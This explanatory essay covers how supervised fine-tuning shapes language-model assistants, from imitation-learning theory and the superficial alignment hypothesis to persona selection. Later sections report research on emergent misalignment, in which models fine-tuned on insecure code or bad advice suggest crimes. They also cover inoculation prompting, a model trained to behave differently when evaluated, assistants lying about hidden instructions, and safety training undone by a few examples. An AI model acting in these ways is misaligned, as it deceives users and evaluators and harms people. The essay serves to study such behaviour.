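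That is a worst case, and whether it applies to language models has been a matter of dispute. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the logarithmic loss, the one SFT uses, can avoid the problem. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \leq 8R \, \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

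In this formula, $J$ is a score to maximise, $R$ is the highest possible total score, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ counts the different behaviours the network could represent. The formula doesn't include the number of steps.

The proof is about whole sequences instead of single steps. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them is in control. The expert's demonstrations are therefore a fair guide to how the learner will do alone. The logarithmic loss keeps this chance small because adding up log probabilities over a reply fits the probability of the whole reply. A loss that only counts wrong steps doesn't limit the chance of disagreement in the same way.

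The guarantee requires a network that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. The network must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that $|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with length. The total score must stay bounded as replies get longer, which is reasonable if a reader gives one mark to the whole reply. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks didn't make the imitator worse. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

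The theory fits labellers less well than it fits a perfectly consistent expert, because ten labellers gave three different openings to one poem. Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary, halving the error takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If each step is scored separately, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the number of steps, even if an expert corrects the learner as it goes.

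The condition that the network can represent the expert is the hardest to meet. A labeller may use a reference book containing information that the network lacks, or a small model may learn from a much larger one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, even when some setting of the network would come close to the expert, minimising the logarithmic loss can pick a worse one, with an error that grows in proportion to the length of the text. They prove that every method that adds up a loss token by token has this weakness in the worst case. Another method avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. Long replies can still turn out well, despite what the older bound might suggest, but they are most at risk when labellers write things that the network can't reproduce.

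### Labellers of unequal skill

The training step weights each labeller by how much they wrote, regardless of quality. If one labeller is careful and two are guessing, and all three write the same amount, two-thirds of what the network learns to copy is guesses.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, try to correct this for tasks in which the answer comes from a fixed list of $K$ options. They give each labeller $i$ a skill value $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1 and model that person's answer as

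$$p_i(y \mid x) = (1 - \beta_i) \cdot \frac{1}{K} + \beta_i \, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $1/K$ is the chance of picking option $y$ by guessing, and $p_\theta$ is the network's prediction. A labeller with a skill of 1 answers as the network predicts, and one with a skill of 0 picks at random. Training adjusts the skill values together with the network, using only the answers and a record of who gave each one.

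The formula discounts surprising answers from unreliable labellers. Suppose a labeller picks one of four options, and the network gives that answer a probability of 0.1. The answer keeps about 78% of the influence it would have in ordinary SFT if the labeller's skill is 0.9, but only 9% if the skill is 0.2.

One test of REALM used Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labeled as personal attacks or not. To get a wide range of skill, the researchers kept the 150 workers who agreed most with a reference answer and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, a 250-million-parameter model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary SFT. On Reddit comments labeled by trained raters of about equal skill, REALM made almost no difference.

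In one simulation, ordinary SFT produced a model that did worse than guessing. The researchers had three artificial labellers answer a two-option test of physical common sense. One was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, so about 37% of the labels were correct. A 780-million-parameter model trained on these labels with ordinary SFT scored 26%, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 76% for REALM. The ordinary model learned to give the most likely label, which was usually wrong. Longer training can make this worse. On a set of science questions, training five times as long lowered ordinary SFT's accuracy from 42.3% to 40.1%, as the model memorised more of the wrong labels.

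These results are hard to apply to chat. The models were small, and a careless labeller can't produce a free-form reply by picking at random from a short list of options. Ghiasvand and colleagues also treat disagreement as error, measured against a correct answer. That makes sense for a science question, but the labeller who refused to insult the landlord wasn't necessarily less skilled than the other nine.

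### Sixteen passes over the data

Even for the replies the training step copies, a lower loss doesn't always mean a better assistant. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's supervised model for 16 epochs, or complete passes through the demonstrations. Its loss on demonstrations kept out of training began to rise after the first epoch, and developers normally stop at that point. They continued because people preferred the replies of models trained for longer. A separate model that predicted human preferences also scored those replies higher, and they used its score to choose the final version.

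The loss depends on the probability the network gives to the exact words a labeller wrote, whereas a person rates the reply the network produces. Further training might push the openings of the landlord's poem to 0.95 for "Sure", 0.04 for "Certainly" and 0.01 for "No". The average loss on new replies from the same labellers would then rise from 0.90 to 1.46, because the network would give too little probability to "Certainly" and "No". But a reader who wanted the poem would get it more often. Extra epochs may have worked partly like a lower temperature, making the assistant more consistent but less varied than its examples. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

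This result comes from training GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, and it isn't a general rule about how long to train. Megrez2's developers made two passes over millions of examples.

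## How much the examples add to the base model

InstructGPT's supervised model learned from about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, very little text compared with its base model's pre-training data. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used only 1,000 examples to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already continue a question as a worksheet, a forum thread or a helpful reply, and on this view post-training mainly makes it give the helpful reply consistently. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough.

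### A thousand examples

Most of LIMA's examples came from the web. The researchers took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum. Another 50 examples came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the last 200 themselves. They wanted varied requests but replies that sounded alike, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and wrote their own answers in a uniform tone.

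LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model from Meta, fine-tuned on this set. Crowd workers compared its replies with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA's reply was judged at least as good as the one from Google's Bard in 58% of cases, and as the one from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset.

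In trials with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not raise the scores, but filtering the answers for quality and style raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's own training data raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a network how dialogue works, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that LIMA had learned this in pre-training.

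LIMA learned refusal less well from the thousand examples, only 13 of which contained a full or partial refusal of a harmful request. It replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep the dog quiet at night, LIMA recommended Benadryl and explained how to give it.

### Assistants without the examples

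If post-training only selects a format, a prompt should be able to select it too. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a prompt of fourteen conversations, 4,600 words in total, placed before the user's request. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning, before they had any tests to aim at. The assistant in them is always polite, helpful and accurate, but it never has to refuse anything. Models with this prompt still did better at picking the less harmful of two responses, and the largest models did best. The models seem to have generalized from the assistant's manner to situations the prompt didn't show.

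Prompting and fine-tuning have slightly different effects, which Askell and colleagues illustrate with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with these numbers in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model trained on them doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it will continue the pattern if someone begins to count. To get the prompt's effect without the prompt, the team used context distillation, which trains the model to give the same probabilities as it would with the conversations in its prompt.

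Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured the effect of post-training token by token. They had Llama-2-chat, Meta's assistant, answer questions by always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens it ranked lower mostly related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The words that carried the facts were usually the base model's first choice too.

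By this measure, a reply of 200 tokens contains about 16 that the base model was unlikely to write. The measure understates the difference between the two models, because the base model continues from words the assistant has already written. A base model probably wouldn't begin a reply with "Thank you for asking! The", but given that opening, it can often finish the reply well. The two models also differ most near the start of a reply, where a few tokens can determine what kind of text follows.

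The team then tried to supply those tokens by prompting alone. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all, before the user's request. The example replies open by engaging with the question, often continue with a numbered list, and end with a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the results from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for the chat version. Mistral-7b, a stronger base model, averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the developer's fine-tuned version.

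Fine-tuning can even make a model forget things. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the Mistral base model with URIAL gave the new name, while the fine-tuned version answered that the name hadn't changed. But Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and used those same two models to evaluate the answers. They also say that coding and mathematics may still need fine-tuning.

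The change isn't necessarily simple just because few tokens differ. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a weak chess program that chooses the same move as a strong one 95% of the time. Knowing which moves to change could still take all the strong program's skill. They ran three experiments to test how little it takes to make a base model follow instructions, and compared each result with a model fine-tuned in the usual way on LIMA's examples. A Llama-2 base model without fine-tuning won 2.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality.

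In the first experiment, researchers deleted the requests and trained the model on the replies alone. It still won 43.3% of the comparisons, apparently because the base model can already match replies to requests. Given a request, the base model assigned the right reply a higher probability than a reply to some other request about 80% of the time, slightly more often than the fine-tuned model did. It rarely writes either reply because it assigns other kinds of text an even higher probability. Training on replies makes all replies more likely, and the request then determines which one appears.

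In the second experiment, each model was trained on a single narrow task. A model trained only on poems, with prompts that gave the title, answered ordinary questions in ordinary prose and won about 23% of the comparisons. One trained on school maths problems did about as well, though it tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as the maths solutions do. The exception was the model trained on chess, which replied with the moves of a game when asked how US states got their names.

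The third experiment used three handwritten rules, with no training, to adjust the base model's probabilities as it generated a reply. The rules made ending the reply steadily more likely, penalised repeated words, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. The resulting replies won 24.4% of the comparisons, although many were merely coherent.

Some base models, such as Olmo 3 Base, have seen chat data in pre-training, which might explain these results. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the main experiments on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included chat data, and got similar results.

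### What style leaves out

Most of this evidence depends on judges choosing the reply they prefer, and judges can favour a reply for its style over its content. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned two copies of the Llama-3 8b base model, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 worked maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged their replies to the same problems using LIMA's judging instructions, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%.

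The same team trained models on growing numbers of examples, up to 15,000 for some tasks, and found that scores followed a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant for each model and task. With an invented $b$ of 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. When they sorted the wrong answers by type, mistakes of format had largely levelled off after 100 examples, but mistakes of reasoning kept falling. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for style and is at best an oversimplification for everything else.

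A different approach is to limit what post-training can change and see how much of its effect survives. The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a score for each token:

$$\ell = W f(x)$$

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, took a Llama-2 base model and retrained only its output layer to match Llama-2-chat's next-word probabilities as closely as possible. The modified model can choose different words, but it computes the same internal state from the preceding text as the base model does. They call whatever it can reproduce of the chat model's behavior superficial.

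| Version of Llama-2 7B | Maths problems solved | Truthful, informative answers | Harm score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Trained on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
| Output layer retrained | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-chat | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

Retraining the output layer reproduced all of the chat model's safety on this test but only about half of its gain in mathematics. One problem was to find the total price of three kinds of pastry. The base model added the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. The model with the new output layer calculated the price of each kind in turn, as the chat model did, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of the chat model's correct answer, 694. Copying the chat model's layout brought the answer much closer, but retraining the output layer was not enough to get the addition right.

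*LIMA*'s examples made this model comply with harmful requests more often than the base model did. By contrast, Askell and colleagues' prompt, which contained no refusals, made models more likely to pick the less harmful of two responses, though that is easier than refusing an openly harmful request. Still, a model that gains a helpful manner evidently doesn't always become more cautious, even if both traits are easy to add.

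Later results on reasoning support this. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the effect of post-training is stylistic, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier work suggested. Olmo 3 Instruct fits this pattern, since it gained most of its competition mathematics score after SFT.

### The shortest program

Part of this dispute is about words. Zhou and colleagues didn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and their critics took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that both sides could test. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it:

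$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $\text{len}(P)$ is the length of program $P$ in bits. A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be enormous, because it would have to cope with ordinary language as well as arithmetic. The second definition lets the program use a model's parameters $\theta$ without counting their length:

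$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful and complex tasks, a short program is enough if it can use a pre-trained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could make. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and others contained a small set of additional parameters. The first two kinds used the model to compress their text. A token with a probability of one half under the model takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The total is the same loss used in pre-training, measured in bits, so examples that are already likely under the base model take up very little space.

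The experiments tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion) on school maths problems, English-to-French translation and IFEval. Most used each model as it was after the first phase of pre-training, before the developers mixed in large amounts of instruction data. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short email, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised the same model's score to 78.4%. Much longer programs barely improved on that.

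The smaller models needed longer programs to reach their best scores. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its highest maths score, 67.6%, and 25 million to reach its highest score on IFEval. SmolLM3's maths score levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all its parameters. After post-training, all of these scores were higher, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to them. Post-training therefore shortened the program needed for a strong score by a factor of hundreds for Olmo 3 and millions for SmolLM3.

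Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may favor post-training, because the developers had included training data for both tests in that stage. The lengths are also upper limits, since someone may find shorter programs. They exclude the work of producing a program, so a small set of additional parameters counts as short even if it took hundreds of thousands of examples to train.

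The definition is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' results. Scores can keep rising with more data because a higher target score needs a longer program, even if a modest target needs only a very short one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues are less persuaded by the output-layer test. Retraining that layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason why a change must be confined to one layer to count as superficial. Chen and colleagues' result still matters for the separate question of which effects of post-training require the network to process text differently.

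### Selecting a character

None of the tasks in the 2026 study is a persona, so applying its measure to one is an extrapolation. But the arithmetic is simple if a base model can already write many characters. Picking out one to which it gives probability $p$ takes

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model gives a patient and helpful expert a one in 1,024 chance of being the author of the next reply. Identifying that author takes ten bits. A word that this expert is twice as likely to use as the other possible authors supplies one bit, so ten such words would make the expert about as likely as all the others combined. This is the calculation that linked "Certainly" and an exclamation mark to effusive labellers, with characters in place of labellers.

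Those ten bits would affect every later reply, because the expert would handle a rude user, a medical question or a request for a weapon differently from other authors. Examples can be "superficial" in the sense that they add little information and still change behaviour a great deal. URIAL's instructions and three examples, one of which deals with a request to torture a friend, raised the safety score of the Llama-2 7b base model from 1.57 to 4.29. Training can also change behaviour just as widely for the worse, as in emergent misalignment, where a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour.

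If a few examples are enough to change a model's behavior, a few more may be enough to undo the change. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples broke a model's safety training. They could restore 88% of the lost effect by reattaching a small component that held the superficial part of that training. Selecting a persona also can't give the network an ability it lacks. Very few bits of information can be enough to make a base model write like a confident accountant, but it can still make accounting mistakes.

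The information in the examples does not always settle which character the model has selected, because it only lowers the probability of characters who would have written something different. Only 13 of LIMA's thousand replies are refusals, so the replies fit an expert who would refuse to help drug a neighbour's dog almost as well as one who would suggest Benadryl.

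## How a model infers a character from examples

A few thousand demonstrations can't cover every request an assistant will receive. For requests they don't cover, the assistant's behaviour depends partly on what kind of writer the network associates with the replies it was trained on. That association comes largely from pre-training, when predicting a document well often required inferring who wrote it.

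### Predicting the author

Text contains clues about its author that help predict what comes next. A reviewer who starts by complaining about a hotel's car park will probably complain about the breakfast too. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model can infer properties of the person likely to have written the text so far, and that these properties then influence the model's next words, much as a speaker's intentions influence speech. He is responding to critics, who often conclude that a model can't learn anything about goals because it is trained only on what people wrote, never on what they wanted or believed. Andreas makes his claim in a narrow sense and calls the models of the time error-prone.

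The pseudonymous writer janus made a related argument the same year in the essay *Simulators*, which distinguishes the network from the characters it simulates. In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied this distinction to AI assistants. He argued that early developers described the assistant in so little detail that the network had to fill in most of the character from elsewhere.

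In February 2026, Marks and colleagues named the basic idea the persona selection model and stated it more precisely, though they don't claim to have originated it. In their account, pre-training teaches a network to simulate real people, fictional characters and AI systems. The network therefore starts post-training with many possible versions of the Assistant, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Post-training makes some versions more likely and others less likely, and refines the result. Several versions remain possible afterwards, so the conversation can still shift which one appears.

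### What sort of character would say this?

Under this model, training on a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply to $x$ with $y$.

This can give a different answer from asking whether $y$ is a good response. Suppose a developer wants the assistant to keep its hidden instructions confidential. When a user asks about them, the assistant could claim not to know them or say that it can't share them. Both responses keep the instructions secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the lie would produce a character more willing to lie in general.

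The rule is an informal version of Bayes' rule. If $c$ is a possible character, then

$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\, P(y \mid x, c')}$$

$P(c)$ is the character's probability before the example, and $P(y \mid x, c)$ is the chance that this character would give the response. The sum in the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that the prompt alone gives no information about the character.

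In an invented case with three possible helpers, a user asks for code that stores customers' addresses and doesn't mention security. The response contains a flaw that would let an attacker read every address.

| Helper | Probability before | Chance of writing the flaw | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.00098 | 0.15 |
| Careless | 0.015 | 0.2 | 0.00300 | 0.46 |
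| Malicious | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.39 |

The products add up to 0.00648, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. After one response, the careful helper has gone from nearly certain to the least likely of the three. The change also affects topics other than programming. If the malicious helper deliberately gives dangerous medical advice, the probability of a character who does that has risen from 0.5% to 39%.

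Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to show students what a flaw looks like. All three helpers comply, so the chance of the response is 1 for each of them. The probabilities stay at 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, even though the code is the same as before.

The size of the shift depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Many well-meaning programmers write insecure code because they don't know better. If the careless helper starts at 0.2 and the careful one at 0.795, the malicious helper ends at only 0.06. That is still more than ten times its starting value. A character gains probability whenever it is more likely than average to have written the response. The rule therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size, which also makes it easy to apply in hindsight. If training on insecure code had produced no noticeable malice, a supporter of the rule could have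 explained this by saying that most people who write such code mean no harm.

### Where gradient descent departs from Bayes

SFT uses gradient descent, which doesn't apply Bayes' rule directly. To compare the two, suppose training could change only the probabilities of the three helpers. Let each helper have a score $s_c$, which the network turns into a probability as it does with token scores. The slope of the log probability of the response is then

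$$\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial s_c} = P(c \mid x, y) - P(c)$$

Each score moves toward the Bayesian answer, but how far it moves depends on the step size. With a step size of 1, the malicious helper's probability rises from 0.005 to 0.016, far short of the Bayesian answer of 0.39.

Repetition has the opposite effect, because gradient descent counts the same evidence again on every pass through the data, while Bayes' rule counts it once. Enough passes over this single example would bring the malicious helper's probability close to 1, since the process settles only when all the probability belongs to the helper most likely to have written the response. Under Bayes' rule, getting that close to 1 would take more evidence, such as a second flawed response from the same helper, which would raise the probability to 0.68.

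A real network also has no separate list of characters. The same parameters determine which character appears and how that character behaves, so training could instead teach the careful helper to write insecure code without changing anything else about it. Training can also teach things that no character knew, such as a developer's own format for calling tools.

Marks and colleagues consider the strict view that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning on evidence somewhat too strong. Results differ in the studies they cite on how much post-training adds. In one, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training data, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Researchers have also found features in post-trained models that the base models lack, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. Many of these features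 relate to refusals or chat template markers.

### Emergent misalignment

The insecure code in the invented case comes from a real experiment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a response containing a security flaw. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

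In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four models. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model on secure code, using the same settings. They then collected 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment.

| Model | Before this fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
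|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two GPT models were as aligned as before after fine-tuning on secure code, so training on code can't explain their decline in alignment. Both Qwen models lost some alignment after the same training, which suggests that part of their decline comes from fine-tuning itself.

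Training data in fields other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they made separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any field produced broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct ones did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

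Models trained on subtly wrong answers became slightly more misaligned than models trained on absurd ones. One would expect this if the network were inferring a character, since someone who tells a patient never to see a doctor may be joking, whereas a plausible error looks more like deceit. Models trained on the absurd answers did give more satirical responses. But Wang and colleagues classed satire as incoherent instead of misaligned, which may account for some of the difference.

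The same team looked for the character inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into separate features. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data and found ten features, out of 2.1 million, that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This is good evidence for selection, because the feature existed before anyone trained the model on bad advice. Researchers have since found similar directions for other traits (persona vectors) and for the assistant's own character (the Assistant Axis).

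The effect is also easy to reverse. After a model had been trained on insecure code, fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely. Strict Bayesian updating would hardly produce this reversal, because 200 ordinary responses are weak evidence against 6,000 flawed ones. In gradient descent, earlier examples persist only through their effect on the parameters, so new examples can quickly outweigh them.

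Occasional mistakes by human demonstrators do not necessarily cause broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained on data people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. When they mixed correct and incorrect synthetic answers, the result depended on the share of incorrect ones.

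It is still unclear why the network doesn't just learn to write bad code and otherwise stay the same. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for that outcome by varying the learning schedule for one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards, which suggests that what a model already associates with a question affects how far the misalignment spreads.

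A shift towards a darker character may not be the whole explanation. Costa and Vicente asked their models to play 100 people and fill in a morality questionnaire as each one. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of answers. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after secure code. Answers by the same character to the same question also became less consistent, although general knowledge showed no measurable loss. Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning damages the network's ability to portray any character, which they call persona-model collapse. The secure-code control weakens this argument somewhat, because their measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure code but also fell by 60% after secure code.

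They also cite a study by Li and colleagues, who found that they could predict harmful responses from how far a question lay from the fine-tuning data. Distance had a different effect when they instead prompted a model to act evil, so fine-tuning may not simply switch the model to an evil persona.

### Changing what an example implies

If misalignment spreads because of what an example implies about its author, developers should be able to prevent it by changing the context but not the response. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches acting.

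Betley and colleagues had already seen this in one of their controls, where the model did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts presented the insecure code as educational. In October 2025, two teams turned the idea into a method called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then remove it when people use the model.

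Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, placed the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat at programming tests, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Training on each dataset normally made GPT-4.1 misaligned, but with the added sentence the misalignment almost disappeared. The models still learned the narrow task of writing insecure code. A placebo prompt that described an assistant that writes code, without mentioning any flaws, had no such effect.

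The dataset of tastes is hard to explain with the persona selection model. In a typical example, an assistant admits to liking out-of-tune recorder solos, which few people would take as a sign of malice. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network detects malign intent in the data anyway. If so, a developer's judgment of what sort of character would give a response may differ from what the network infers.

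A simpler experiment shows how selective the method can be. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers to maths problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters, then tested it with prompts that included a request to be concise. If the training prompts had included an instruction to respond in Spanish, 75% of the model's replies were in capitalised English. If they had included an instruction to use capitals, 96% were in Spanish without capitals. Without the request to be concise, the share of capitalised English fell to 35%.

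The arithmetic of the training step helps explain this. Once the instruction has made Spanish words likely, their slope is close to zero, so the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish. The capitals are still unlikely, so training continues to change the parameters that produce them.

A user's request for insecure code makes the code innocent. The sentence about a malicious assistant has a slightly different effect because it presents the author as malicious in this context, which may limit what the network learns to similar contexts. The misaligned behaviour can still appear in those contexts. Tan and colleagues brought it back in the insecure-code models with the prompt "You are evil", and to some extent even with "You write secure code". The models from Betley's educational control also gave some misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class.

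Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the method in four other settings and asked which instructions work best. They expected the best ones to be those that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it worked was 0.90 for using a misleading shortcut to rate restaurant reviews, 0.69 for writing abusive Reddit replies, and 0.57 both for flattering users who get their sums wrong and for cheating on programming tests.

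The exceptions show that the explanation is incomplete. Before training, no instruction made the Qwen 2 base model cheat, probably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions. Several still reduced cheating after training. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was, despite the small difference in wording. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to produce the bad behaviour in tests of emergent misalignment, perhaps because the models refuse. Asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" produced more bad behaviour.

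The method also has drawbacks. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to behave badly when someone asked it to. Developers must know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent, and early results suggest the protection can weaken with longer training.

### Learning from statements about the assistant

A model can learn about a character from descriptions as well as demonstrations, just as readers learn about Hamlet from what other characters say about him as well as from his own lines. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin.

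In a similar experiment in 2025, Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron, an open model, on documents stating that it adds type hints only when someone is evaluating it. Type hints are notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects. As in the earlier experiment, the model came to behave as described, adding type hints when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated or when it could infer this from the context.

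An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that facts a model has learned about a character can also influence later training. They first used demonstrations to teach Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant named Alice speaks German and one named Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained the model on more German answers, always with the prompt "You are Alice." Bob continued to speak Spanish. When they skipped the first stage, the same German answers made Bob speak German too. Without that stage, the model did not already associate Alice with German, so it learned to answer in German generally. A version in which Alice wrote in capitals worked less well.

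These results extend the persona selection model beyond prompt-response pairs. News reports and stories about chatbots are also evidence about how assistants behave, so some developers now train on fiction about well-behaved AI.

### Answers that no character would give

Assistants sometimes behave in ways that are hard to attribute to any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its written reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and called it correct. People rarely change their minds like this about simple arithmetic.

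Marks and colleagues suspect that the network was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who is knowledgeable and one who tends to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They attribute some other mistakes to the network's limits. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. Similarly, when an assistant miscounts the letters in a word, the network may be portraying a competent person but be unable to work out the answer that person would give.

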